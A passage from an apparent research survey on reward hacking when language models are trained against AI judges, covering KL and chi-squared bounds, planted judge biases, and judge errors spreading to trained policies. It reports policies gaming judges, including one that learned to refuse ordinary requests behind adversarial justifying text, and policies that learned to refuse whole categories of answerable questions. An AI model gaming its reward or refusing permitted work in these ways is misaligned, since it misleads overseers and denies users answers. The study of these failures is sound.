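*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) may explain some of this variation. For each flaw, it combines how often the judge accepts it with how often the starting policy produces it, a measure called exposure. Over 24 GRPO runs, exposure ranked an exploited flaw above an unexploited one 97% of the time, compared with 94% for the judge's false-positive rate alone, 85% for the flaw's frequency alone, and 38% for the judge's overall accuracy, which is worse than chance. Frequency matters because training can reinforce only what the policy writes. Wang's runs produced 64 answers per step, or 9,600 in 150 steps, so a flaw that occurs once in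 100,000 answers would probably never have come up. The judges in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* could compare each answer with a reference, so its percentages may not apply to Wang's runs. But its result suggests the dispute is somewhat misplaced, since neither a judge's average accuracy nor its lead over the policy identifies the mistakes that this particular policy is likely to make.

### Judges that reason before they score

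Wang's judges had to answer at once, and an obvious improvement is to let a judge think first. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested this on open-ended requests, which have no answer key. They used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, as a stand-in for the true objective and had it score answers from 0 to 9. They trained smaller judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, to reproduce its scores. Some judges learned to give only a score, while others also learned to imitate its written reasoning. They then froze the judges and trained three policies against them with GRPO, each with 4 to 8 billion parameters, for up to 1,200 steps.

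The policies exploited every non-reasoning judge. The training judge's scores climbed towards 9, while gpt-oss-120b's scores eventually fell. Larger judges delayed the fall and allowed a higher peak, but they did not prevent it. A KL penalty didn't prevent it either, and nor did rubrics that gpt-oss-120b wrote for each request.

Policies trained with 4B and 8B reasoning judges kept getting higher scores from gpt-oss-120b. This would have been hard to predict from ordinary tests of the judges. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with gpt-oss-120b, the 14B judge without reasoning scored 87.8 and the 4B judge with reasoning scored 85.9. Yet the smaller, slightly less accurate judge seemed to produce much better policies.

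An 8B Llama policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge had learned to refuse ordinary requests and to surround each refusal with text that made it look justified. The researchers found that it did so consistently in the 100 answers they inspected. They rewrote gpt-oss-120b's instructions several times to counter the trick, but the judge still gave the answers high marks. The trick also worked on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark in which a different model, GPT-4.1, compares pairs of answers. In creative writing the policy scored 89.6%, ahead of Google's much larger Gemini 2.5. A policy trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers scored 90.8%, and it also used adversarial text.

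The stand-in for the true objective, gpt-oss-120b, failed along with the reasoning judges, so the scores made those judges look successful. This may be partly because the judges had learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b and so probably shared its weaknesses. When Liu, Yu and colleagues trained reasoning judges without that imitation stage, the policies exploited them in the usual way, and gpt-oss-120b gave the policies low scores. But the imitation stage doesn't explain why the policies also exploited GPT-4.1's weaknesses.

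The sharp rise in scores came only after 700 to 1,000 steps, so a shorter experiment would have missed it. The effect also varied in strength, and policies that started from two Qwen models scored lower on Arena-Hard. All the policies were small by current standards. The experiment shows that a weak policy can find arguments that work on much larger judges, but not how often stronger policies would do so.

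### Biases planted in a rubric grader

In a natural judge, researchers have to guess which weakness a policy has found. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted weaknesses of their own. They describe the score that a judge gives an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ as

$$J(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + B(y) + \epsilon,$$

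where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's true quality, $B$ is the effect of the judge's biases, and $\epsilon$ is noise. They define exploitation as a period of training in which the average of $B$ rises while average true quality stays flat or falls.

An experimenter who sees only $J$ can't tell how much of it reflects quality. The researchers therefore used two graders, both built on the 27B model Qwen3.5. One scored the answer against a rubric. The other checked for a single feature and added a bonus of 0.5 when it found it. Suppose a plain answer gets 0.6 for quality, and a worse answer that contains self-praise gets 0.4. If the planted preference is for self-praise, the bonus raises the worse answer's total to 0.9, above the plain answer's 0.6.

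Researchers planted four preferences in a frozen AI judge, one at a time: particular words, a fixed layout, phrases of blessing, and self-praise. For each preference, they trained a 4B-parameter policy once on instruction-following tasks and once on health questions. The policy exploited the planted preference in six of the eight settings.

| Task | Planted preference | Onset (step) | Odds ratio |
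|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Blessings | 68 | 1.02 |
| Health | Particular words | 91 | 0.91 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 116 | 1.09 |
| Instructions | Fixed layout | 301 | 0.86 |
| Health | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |

The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in successful and unsuccessful answers during the first 60 steps. A ratio below 1 means it was rarer in successful answers. Features with low ratios took much longer to spread, probably because a feature common in good answers spreads as the policy learns to write them, whereas self-praise at first had to compete with good answers. Six runs of one small policy are weak evidence for a general rule, but this explanation is consistent with the finding that a flaw's initial frequency affects whether a model learns it during training.

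The damage varied with the planted preference. The starting policy scored 42.8 on HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations, and normal training without a planted bias raised this to 47.4. Training with a planted preference for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. With the preferences for words and blessings, the policy still improved, to 44.4 and 43.2 respectively, so a developer without the normal run for comparison would have seen a modest success.

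The planted preferences make the experiment easy to interpret but also simplify it. Natural biases overlap, and a policy may exploit several at once. The rubric grader used as a stand-in for true quality is also a language model, and it has biases that nobody planted or measured.

Because the onsets were known, Wang, Hao and colleagues could also test whether an AI agent could spot exploitation from the training logs alone. The agent saw the prompts, answers, rubrics and combined scores, but not the separate quality score or any hint of the planted preference. Its best version compared early answers with late ones and placed the onset an average of 20 steps from the reference point. Simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed three of the six cases. All six runs contained exploitation, so the comparison does not measure the rate of false alarms on healthy runs.

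## What a limit on distance from the starting model guarantees

A KL penalty, or a fixed limit on the KL divergence, keeps the policy close to the starting model. Experiments show roughly how true quality changes as the policy moves away from that model, and a short proof bounds the change for any policy that stays within a limit. But the bound is informative only at distances much smaller than training usually covers.

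### How true quality rises and falls with distance

The standard measurements come from OpenAI's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which replaced human raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its score as the true objective. The researchers used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these labels, then optimised a policy against each proxy.

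They did this in two ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the policy itself stays the same. It writes $n$ answers, and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. The chosen answers follow a distribution that lies $\ln n - (n-1)/n$ nats from the policy's own, so picking the best of 1,000 answers uses about 5.9 nats. The other method was reinforcement learning. With $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, the gain in gold score followed

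$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted separately for each method. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets the early gain and $\beta$ the later loss. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, for example, best-of-$n$ gains most at 6.25 nats and has lost the whole gain by 25.

These formulas are fits to data, but the first one, which Gao and colleagues chose using values of $n$ up to 1,000, also predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$. Policy size mattered less, and a 6B policy peaked at almost the same distance as a 1.2B one. This is some evidence against the view that a stronger policy exploits a given judge sooner, though only two sizes were compared. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement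 learning formula also fits methods that train no separate reward model, using win rates judged by GPT-4 instead of the gold score.

A KL penalty made the policy stop moving away from the starting model sooner, but at any given KL distance the gold score was no better than without the penalty. Gao and colleagues compare the effect to early stopping, and warn that it may depend on the training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting model, measured in KL, than best-of-$n$ did for a similar improvement, so the same KL distance can correspond to very different amounts of optimisation. Policies have also learned to refuse whole categories of requests while training under a KL penalty.

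How far a policy can usefully go depends on how much feedback the reward model learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, modelled this with answers whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. After $M$ comparisons and a move of at most $K$ nats, the expected gain is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}},$$

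where $p$ is the share of answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ passes the logarithm, moving further can't raise this ceiling, because the comparisons don't contain enough information about which answers are better. Extra labels raise it slowly. If $p = 1$, going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 raises the useful distance from 9.9 to 12.2 nats. Aouad and colleagues tested the square-root-of-a-logarithm form with a 70B gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, and it fitted well. It describes the most that training can gain, though, and a developer worried about a bad judge needs to know the most that it can lose.

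### A bound that holds for any judge

Part of the same proof answers this question. Suppose the true score $r$ always lies between 0 and 1, and let $\mu$ be the starting model's average score. For any positive number $t$, a standard inequality says that

$$t\,\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\mu\big) \;\le\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \ln \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{t(r-\mu)}\big].$$

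Because $r$ stays between 0 and 1, the last term is at most $t^2/8$, a result known as Hoeffding's lemma. Writing $K$ for the divergence and dividing by $t$, the change in the average score is at most $K/t + t/8$. This is smallest at $t = \sqrt{8K}$. Repeating the argument with $1-r$ covers falls as well as rises, so

$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[r]\,\big| \;\le\; \sqrt{K/2}.$$

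This bound is a form of Pinsker's inequality. The judge doesn't appear in it, so it holds even if the judge always prefers the worst answer.

| KL divergence (nats) | Largest change the bound allows |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.58 |
| 15 | 2.74 |

At 0.02 nats the bound is close to exact. If a policy's rate of bad answers rises from 50% to 60%, its average score falls by 0.1 and it moves 0.0201 nats from the starting model. At 2 nats or more the bound rules nothing out, because a score between 0 and 1 can't change by more than 1.

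A better proof would not strengthen the guarantee much at a limit of 5 nats. Suppose the starting model gives a bad answer 0.67% of the time and a perfect one otherwise. A policy that gives only those bad answers is $-\ln 0.0067$ nats away, or about 5 nats. Its true score is 0, compared with 0.993 for the starting model.

Policies began exploiting two of Wang's judges at 5 nats or more from the starting model, well inside the range where the bound guarantees nothing. A limit of 2 nats would have stopped those runs before the measured onset. But this result covers only two judges and two small policies, and another judge might have a weakness closer to the starting model.

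A limit of 0.02 nats is also very restrictive. If the judge's score lies between 0 and 1, a penalty of strength $\tau = 5$ is enough to keep the policy that maximises the penalised objective within that limit. Under that penalty, an answer that scores 1 becomes only 22% more likely relative to an answer that scores 0. The bound also applies in both directions, so it limits gains as well as losses to 0.1.

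The guarantee also concerns averages. An average of 0.02 nats could consist of 2 nats on 1% of the prompts and no movement on the rest, so the policy could fail completely on that 1%. Even if the policy stays within 0.02 nats on every prompt, a fault that appears in 1% of answers can spread to about 3.6% of them. If the fault is dangerous advice, this increase matters much more than the small change in the average score suggests.

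### What happens when the reference moves

If developers train in rounds and always measure distance from the original model, the bound stays the same however many rounds they run. But if they make each round's policy the reference for the next, the limit applies to each round separately, and $n$ rounds at $K$ nats each can change the true score by up to $n\sqrt{K/2}$. Ten rounds at 0.02 nats each could therefore change the true score by 1, which is its whole range.

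The sum is only slightly pessimistic. If a fault appears in 5% of answers and spreads as fast as a limit of 0.02 nats per round allows, it reaches about 10% after one round, 43% after five and 88% after ten. By then the policy is about 2.3 nats from the original model, although the ten limits add up to only 0.2 nats. If the limit had been measured from the original model in every round, the fault could not have exceeded 10%.

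The square root of the divergence comes closer to adding up across rounds, and Gao and colleagues used this as an assumption when they considered repeated training. If $k$ rounds each cover a distance $d/k$, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same, their formula predicts a final gain of

$$d\,(\alpha - \beta\ln d + \beta \ln k).$$

This is $\beta d \ln k$ better than covering the same distance in one round. The prediction is much more optimistic than the bound because it assumes that each round trains a new reward model on fresh human feedback. The bound doesn't need this assumption, so it also covers loops in which a faulty judge keeps pushing the model in the same direction.

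Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested repeated training with a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of human raters. Their policy had 410 million parameters, and most of their proxy reward models had 70 million. In each of four rounds, the gold model compared pairs of the latest policy's answers to 1,000 instructions. The researchers trained a new proxy on these comparisons, then trained the policy for 6,000 steps. They ran most variants eight times with different random seeds.

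After one round, policies that had moved more than about 200 nats scored below zero on the gold model. By the fourth round, the variants that restarted the policy from the original model each time still scored above zero at large distances. The best of these trained each new proxy on all the comparisons collected so far. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed from round to round. However, most methods improved little after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained.

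Continuing from the previous round's policy worked much worse. Distance accumulated, the policy over-optimised again in the second round, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. Starting each round partway between the last round's starting point and its trained policy produced steady improvement, but could not recover the worst runs. Better judges in later rounds did not reliably undo the damage from earlier rounds.

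Restarts and new labels from the gold model together protected the policies, and the gold model was also the standard of success. The KL penalty was too weak to explain the good results. Wolf and colleagues set its strength to 0.0001, so a policy at a KL distance of 200 nats lost only 0.02 points of reward. The experiment did not test a loop that gets its new labels from a fallible AI judge, which would have the restarts but not the outside signal.

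Moving the reference can still be useful. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that resetting the reference of the KL penalty led training to flatter regions, where small changes to the model's parameters matter less and the reward was more accurate. Penalising large gradients, which seeks out such regions directly, beat a KL penalty in a range of experiments and prevented policies from exploiting an AI judge on mathematics tasks. These results suggest that where a policy moves can matter more than how far. Resetting the reference still doesn't restore the bound, because each reset allows the policy to move further from the starting model.

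### When a tiny distance buys an enormous reward

So far the true score has been bounded, but the judge's score may not be. A KL limit can then fail in a different way. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is true utility and $X$ is the judge's error. The outcome depends on how often the starting model produces answers for which $X$ is very large. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential $e^{-st}$ with $s > 0$, so extreme values, though rare, are common enough to matter.

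Kwa and colleagues proved that if reward is heavy-tailed under the starting model, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from that model. Their construction raises the probability that the error exceeds $t$ to $c/t$, which adds at least about $c$ to the average reward. Suppose the error exceeds $t$ with probability $e^{-\sqrt{t}}$ under the starting model, and let $c = 10$. The last column below shows the order-2 Rényi divergence, another measure of distance.

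| Error threshold $t$ | Share of answers above it | KL (nats) | Order-2 Rényi (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.092 | 86 |
| 1 million | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0099 | 977 |
| 100 million | 1 in 10 million | 0.0010 | 9,968 |

Each of these policies gains at least 10 points of reward while nearly all of its answers stay the same. The Pinsker bound still applies to a true score between 0 and 1, and at such small distances it ensures that true quality hardly changes. The main danger here is therefore a large gain in reward with almost no real improvement, rather than a terrible policy. Kwa and colleagues expect the same failure when developers cap the divergence or adjust the penalty during training to hold the divergence near a target, but they support this with an informal argument, not a proof.

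With light tails, a bounded divergence allows only a bounded gain in reward. If $V$ and $X$ are independent and both light-tailed, and $V$ has no upper limit, the best policy's true utility grows without limit as the penalty weakens. This second result depends heavily on the independence assumption, which the researchers say seems to fail in practice. For example, a judge that overrates long answers makes errors that depend on length, and length is often related to quality.

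They also examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and found scores that looked mostly light-tailed. A search for token sequences with extreme scores also suggested light tails. Using the highest-scoring sequence in 1% of answers would have raised the average reward by only about 0.026, while adding more than 13 nats of KL divergence from the starting model. Even if a bad policy exists, training may not find it.

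Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward rules out this failure, and many AI judges give bounded rewards, such as a rating from 1 to 10 or a probability of "Yes". But bounded rewards can still be exploited in the ordinary way, as they were in Wang's experiments.

For rewards without such limits, a different measure of distance can help. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* that a limit on Rényi divergence keeps the reward finite for tails of the kind in this example, where a KL limit fails. This is because, as the table shows, the KL divergence shrinks towards zero as the errors become more extreme, while the Rényi divergence grows. In their experiments, Rényi penalties also kept the judge's score closer to a gold score than KL penalties did. Their theorem limits how far the reward can inflate,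 but bad answers can still receive a reward within that limit.

### A bound that uses the judge's accuracy

To guarantee an improvement, a proof needs some premise about the judge. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, assume that its scores have a correlation of $r > 0$ with the true reward on the starting model's answers. They measure distance with the chi-squared divergence,

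$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} - 1\right].$$

The $\chi^2$ divergence is the average, over the policy's answers, of how many times as likely each answer has become, minus one. An answer that has become 100 times as likely contributes 99 to this average, but only $\ln 100$, or about 4.6, to the KL divergence. The order-2 Rényi divergence is $\ln(1+\chi^2)$, so a limit on one is also a limit on the other.

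The proof is short if we rescale both scores to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on the starting model's answers. The judge's score is then $r$ times the true reward plus $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times an error that is uncorrelated with it. A policy can raise the average of that error by at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. If $\Delta J$ is the rise in the judge's score and $\Delta R$ the change in true reward, both in standard deviations, then

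$$\Delta R \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\Delta J - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

Suppose the correlation is 0.8, the judge's score has risen by 0.8 standard deviations, and $\chi^2$ is 1. The true reward must then have risen by at least 0.25. If $\chi^2$ is 4 instead, the bound is −0.5, so the true reward may have fallen. A policy with a positive bound may not exist, but a developer who finds one knows that it has a higher true reward than the starting model. In the terms used for training loops, this is an alignment guarantee, and the correlation is the premise that connects the judge to the true objective.

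The bound stops being useful at about the same distances as Pinsker's. The Rényi divergence is never smaller than the KL divergence, so a policy with a KL divergence of 5 nats from the starting model has a $\chi^2$ of at least 147. With a correlation of 0.8, the judge's average score would have to rise by more than 7 standard deviations before the bound became positive. If the scores run from 0 to 1, with an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3, the average can't rise by more than 1.7 standard deviations.

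The penalty can still work better in practice than its guarantee implies. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a language model using a small reward model and treated a larger one as the true reward. The starting policy scored 16.37 on the true reward, and training without a penalty lowered this to 9.16. At the best setting for each penalty, the policy scored 16.81 with KL and 16.94 with chi-squared. Both penalties prevented the drop, and the difference between them was small, although the chi-squared results varied less across five runs. A developer who can't see the true reward would have trouble finding the best setting.

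The choice of what to measure mattered more in tasks with many steps. In a simulation of insulin dosing, policies that stayed close to the starting policy in each decision still let patients' glucose go far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues got better results by penalising differences in the states that the policy reached. The two approaches are equivalent for a chatbot that answers one prompt, but they differ for an agent that uses tools or holds a long conversation.

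Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, call the earlier method's protection in the worst case weak. They train the policy against the least favourable reward that still has the assumed correlation with the judge. For a given policy this worst case has an exact formula, which in the same units is

$$\Delta R \;\ge\; r\,\Delta J - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - (\Delta J)^2}.$$

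In the example with a $\chi^2$ of 1, it raises the guaranteed improvement modestly, from 0.25 to 0.28. But across five simulated environments, their method consistently had better worst-case results than the method of Laidlaw and colleagues.

Both bounds depend on $r$, the correlation between the judge's scores and trusted scores on the starting model's answers. The judge's scores alone can't determine $r$, so someone has to score a sample of those answers by a trusted standard. If the starting model is replaced after each round, $r$ can change, and each replacement requires a new sample of trusted scores. For example, a judge that agreed well with people on the original model's answers may agree much less on those of its fifth successor.

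## Errors that a trained model inherits from its judge

A judge whose scores correlate well with trusted scores can still get one small kind of question wrong nearly every time. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, looked for inherited errors of this sort in 814 training runs and found that a mistake about a single answer mostly stayed confined to that question, while a mistake about a kind of question spread to questions the policy had never seen.

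### Paying a model to say "I don't know"

Yue and Vance trained two open models, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, to answer short factual questions or reply "I don't know." An answer scored 1 if the grader accepted it and 0 if not, while "I don't know" scored 0.5. Answering therefore had a higher expected score only when the grader was more likely than not to accept the answer. Most runs used GRPO for 120 steps on 750 questions, with a KL penalty of strength 0.2, followed by a test on about 750 new questions.

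The AI judges saw the question and the answer, but no reference answer, and gave a probability that the answer was correct. With an acceptance threshold of 0.5, a 9B Qwen judge was too lenient to teach a model to abstain. After training with this judge, Llama gave 18 wrong answers per 100 new questions, compared with 11 after training with an answer key. The researchers therefore also ran stricter versions, raising each judge's threshold until it accepted only 50% or 35% of the untrained policy's answers.

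A grader that accepts a smaller share of answers than are right must reject some right answers, however much it knows. If a share $\rho$ of the answers is right and the grader accepts a share $A$ of all answers, it must reject at least $1 - A/\rho$ of the right ones. On PopQA, one of the three question sets, 83% of Llama's answers were right, so a grader that accepted 35% of the answers had to reject at least 58% of the right ones. The grader's biases then affect which right answers it rejects.

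### Why a mistake about one answer stays with its question

A lenient judge accepts some wrong answers, and the policy learns them. On training questions, the judge that trained a policy accepted its wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. On new questions, the difference was only 3 points.

Yue and Vance also built a grader whose errors had no pattern to learn. It accepted a wrong answer whenever a hash of the question and answer (the output of a fixed scrambling function) fell within a certain 35% of its range. After training, this grader accepted 83–85% of the policy's wrong answers to the training questions but 35–36% of those to new questions, which is what chance would give.

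Training made the policy more likely to give a particular wrong answer to a particular question. Because a new question calls for a different answer, the error can carry over only if the policy recognises something in the new question or in the form of its own answer. The researchers measured how much each error carried over by dividing its effect on new questions by its effect on training questions.

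| What the grader got wrong | Share of the effect that carried over |
|---|---|
| Accepted wrong answers picked by a hash | 0.01 |
| Rejected right answers on a random half of the questions of every type | 0.04 |
| Accepted wrong answers that other judges did not | 0.09 |
| Accepted long wrong answers | 0.67 |
| Rejected right answers on certain types of question | 0.77–0.87 |

Correct verdicts, too, mostly affected only the questions they were given on. Yue and Vance compared trained policies with the untrained model, which sampled 32 answers to each question and abstained where they agreed least. At equal abstention rates, policies trained with the answer key scored 0.8 points lower than the untrained model on a 100-point scale. Policies trained with Claude Sonnet 5.5, a far stronger judge, scored 0.3 points higher than the untrained model, which is within the margin of error. In a question-by-question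 comparison, the graders' knowledge corrected about one new answer in a hundred. Training mainly taught the policy to estimate its own uncertainty without drawing 32 samples.

Factual questions probably make this result more likely, since knowing the capital of one country doesn't help a model name the capital of another. A judge of mathematics might reward a method that works on other problems, but the experiment doesn't test that.

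### How eleven rejections cost a whole category

Before training, Llama knew the capitals of 187 former states, such as the Ottoman Empire and Yugoslavia, on a test list. None of the test questions appeared in training, but 17 of the PopQA training questions asked about other former states. Llama answered 12 of those 17 correctly, and the Qwen judge, at its strictest threshold, rejected 11 of the 12 correct answers. After training, Llama replied "I don't know" when asked for 98% of those 187 capitals, while it still answered almost every question about present-day countries.

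The judge rejected answers that it rated as probably correct. It gave "Rome" a 0.96 probability of being the correct capital of the Roman Republic, but at this threshold it accepted only answers above 0.98. The threshold therefore led the judge to accept answers to one kind of question and reject answers to another because of a small difference in confidence.

Llama could still name the capitals after training. When Yue and Vance blocked the model from writing "I don't know", it gave the right capital for 94% of the questions it had refused to answer.

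The judges' strictness accounts for part of the loss. The researchers trained other policies with an answer key that also rejected right answers at random, and chose runs that abstained as often as the policies trained with the judges. In these runs, Llama still refused about half of the questions about capitals of former states, and Qwen about a fifth. With the four strict judges, Llama refused 89–98% and Qwen 53–82%.

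To test whether the twelve verdicts caused the rest, Yue and Vance replaced the judge with a fixed set of verdicts. They copied its rejections at a more lenient threshold, where it accepted as many answers as the answer key did, and then set the verdicts on the twelve answers by hand. With all twelve accepted, Llama refused an average of 5% of the unseen former-state capitals over three runs, compared with 90% when all twelve were rejected. It refused far more in every run with the twelve rejected than in any run with them accepted, although they made up 1.6% of the training questions.

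A similar test with a strict judge's rejections shows how quickly the damage grows. There were two runs for each figure.

| Training answers rejected, out of 12 | Llama's refusals | Qwen's refusals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 | 85% | 41% |
| 8 | 91% | 81% |
| 12 | 97% | 76% |

The policy can also treat two kinds of question more differently than its judge does. A strict judge based on OLMo, another open model, rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day ones. After training with that judge, Llama refused 89% of the questions about former states and 5% of those about present-day ones. It even refused to name 62% of the former-state capitals that the judge would have accepted.

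This sharpening can also make the policy's error rate lower than the judge's. At the more lenient threshold, the OLMo judge rejected 44% of Llama's correct answers about former states, but the trained policy refused only 7%. Qwen also usually refused questions about a smaller share of these capitals than its judge rejected. So a developer can't use a judge's error rate on a category to predict how much of that category the policy will refuse to answer.

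The losses extended beyond capitals. Because the judges had often rejected correct answers to questions of the form "In what country is X?", Yue and Vance tested the saved policies on 2,569 new questions that included this type. After training with a judge, Llama refused 83% of the country questions it had previously answered correctly and consistently. It refused 42% after training with equally strict random rejections, and 3% after training with the answer key.

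### Why a jury and the usual statistics missed it

Combining several judges helps if they make different mistakes. Suppose five judges each have a 30% chance of rejecting a correct answer. If their mistakes are independent, a majority rejects it only 16% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority rejects it 30% of the time, as often as a single judge would.

The real judges often made the same errors, even though different companies and institutes had developed them. When one of four judges rejected a correct PopQA answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it in 76–88% of cases. A jury of five judges, deciding by majority vote, separated right from wrong answers better than any of them alone, with an AUC of 0.90 on Llama's answers compared with 0.82–0.87 for the single judges. But when the jury was made as strict as the single judges, it rejected ten of Llama's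 twelve training answers about former states, and Llama then refused to answer 95% of the unseen questions about them. Zhou's panel had failed in a similar way because its three judges accepted the same wrong answers. Shared errors also limit how much a second AI judge can help monitor a training loop.

Accuracy and the rate of abstention did not reveal the problem. Policies trained with strict judges refused 25.5 known answers per 100 new questions, and those trained with equally strict random rejections refused 26.6. The judges changed which questions the policies refused but not how many. In the test with twelve hand-set verdicts, the policies that lost the category abstained on 6% of ordinary new questions, while those that kept it abstained on 8%. The policies that lost the category also had a lower reward (71.4 versus 74.1), but a developer with only one of the two runs would have had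 no reason to suspect a lost category.

Yue and Vance suggest counting refusals separately for each kind of question. They also suggest that, before training, developers take the answers the untrained model gives consistently and count how often the judge rejects them for each kind of question. For Llama, this count predicted fairly well which kinds the policy would refuse under strict judges (a rank correlation of 0.65), but it was nearly useless at the more lenient threshold (0.14).

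Both checks depend on dividing the questions in the right way. Among ten kinds of question, those about capitals had the lowest rejection rate in the training data, because most of them concerned familiar countries. But that category also included the questions about former states, so a developer who treated all capital questions as one group would have ranked them as the safest kind and overlooked the former states.

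### A vote of the untrained model as the grader

A grader may not need much knowledge if what it knows barely carries over to new questions. Yue and Vance sampled 32 answers to each training question from the untrained policy. If at least 20 agreed, their shared answer became the answer key for that question. Otherwise, only "I don't know" earned a reward. Yue and Vance fixed this key before training began, so the policy could not change it, as it can in schemes that update the vote during training.

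The table shows Llama's results on PopQA. The score is the training reward recalculated with the true answers. A score of 100 means every answer was right, and "I don't know" counts as 50.

| Source of reward | Score on new questions | Known former-state capitals refused |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 80.7 | – |
| Answer key | 83.7 | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 84.2 | 0% |
| Untrained policy's own vote | 82.9 | 11% |
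| Qwen judge, threshold 0.5 | 81.7 | 0% |
| Qwen judge, accepts 50% | 74.3 | 88% |
| Qwen judge, accepts 35% | 69.0 | 98% |

Across both policies and all three sets of questions, the vote scored an average of 0.2 points below the answer key, with an interval from 1.1 below to 0.7 above. This is a close match, but the answer key was flawed on one set, where it compared answers with short reference strings and rejected 37–39% of those that a separate audit counted as right. Four of the six Qwen runs trained with this key ended up saying "I don't know" to every question, while none of the 18 runs trained with the vote at this setting did.

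The vote failed when many of the model's samples agreed on a wrong answer. For Qwen on the trivia set, answers on which 20 to 25 samples agreed were right only 47% of the time, so the vote rewarded many answers where the model should have refused. Training with the vote scored 3.4 points lower than training with the answer key. Requiring 27 matching samples fixed this, but the researchers needed labelled questions to find that threshold. The method therefore replaces most of the labels, but still needs a few to determine how much agreement is enough to trust an answer.

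All of this comes from small policies, short answers and one round of training. The policies never became judges for a successor, so the experiment is evidence of inheritance but not of drift. Without the KL penalty, between 22% and 94% of the policies' answers to new questions changed, and accuracy fell by about half in two Llama runs with a lenient judge. Each setting had only two to six runs, and results could vary widely between them. Five Llama runs with the Qwen judge at the more lenient threshold refused anywhere from 10% to 68% of the former-state capitals. Yue and Vance also looked for the same effect in open-ended requests, some of them harmful. The judges' rejections of harmless answers did not cluster by category, so the researchers could not test whether such a bias would spread.

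### Traits that pass through meaningless data

A person could recognise "former states" as a category once they knew to look for it, but other traits can pass between models through data in which a reader would find no sign of them. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the original 2025 experiment, in which Cloud and colleagues instructed a teacher model to be obsessed with, for example, cats, and had it continue sequences of numbers. A student model trained on those numbers sometimes began to name cats as its favourite animal, although the data never mentioned them. The effect appeared in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and in a small Qwen model. The 2026 paper attributes it to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added parameters, so the effect may depend on how developers train the student.

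In that experiment the teacher wrote the training data. An AI judge usually writes nothing that the policy imitates. Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, therefore tested whether a trait could pass through the judge's choices alone. An ordinary 7B Qwen model wrote five number sequences for each prompt. A second copy, instructed to love a particular animal, acted as the judge. For each sequence $c$, the researchers calculated

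$$\Delta s(c) = \log p_{\text{biased}}(c) - \log p_{\text{neutral}}(c),$$

which measures how much more likely the sequence became when the judge had the instruction to love the animal. They labelled the sequence with the highest value as preferred and the one with the lowest as rejected, then trained the first model on these pairs. As a check, they trained another copy with the labels swapped.

Direct Preference Optimization learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model. With this method, the normally trained copy gave the target animal a higher probability than the swapped copy did on 82% of questions for cats and 96% for lions. For pandas, it did so on 52%, which is close to chance.

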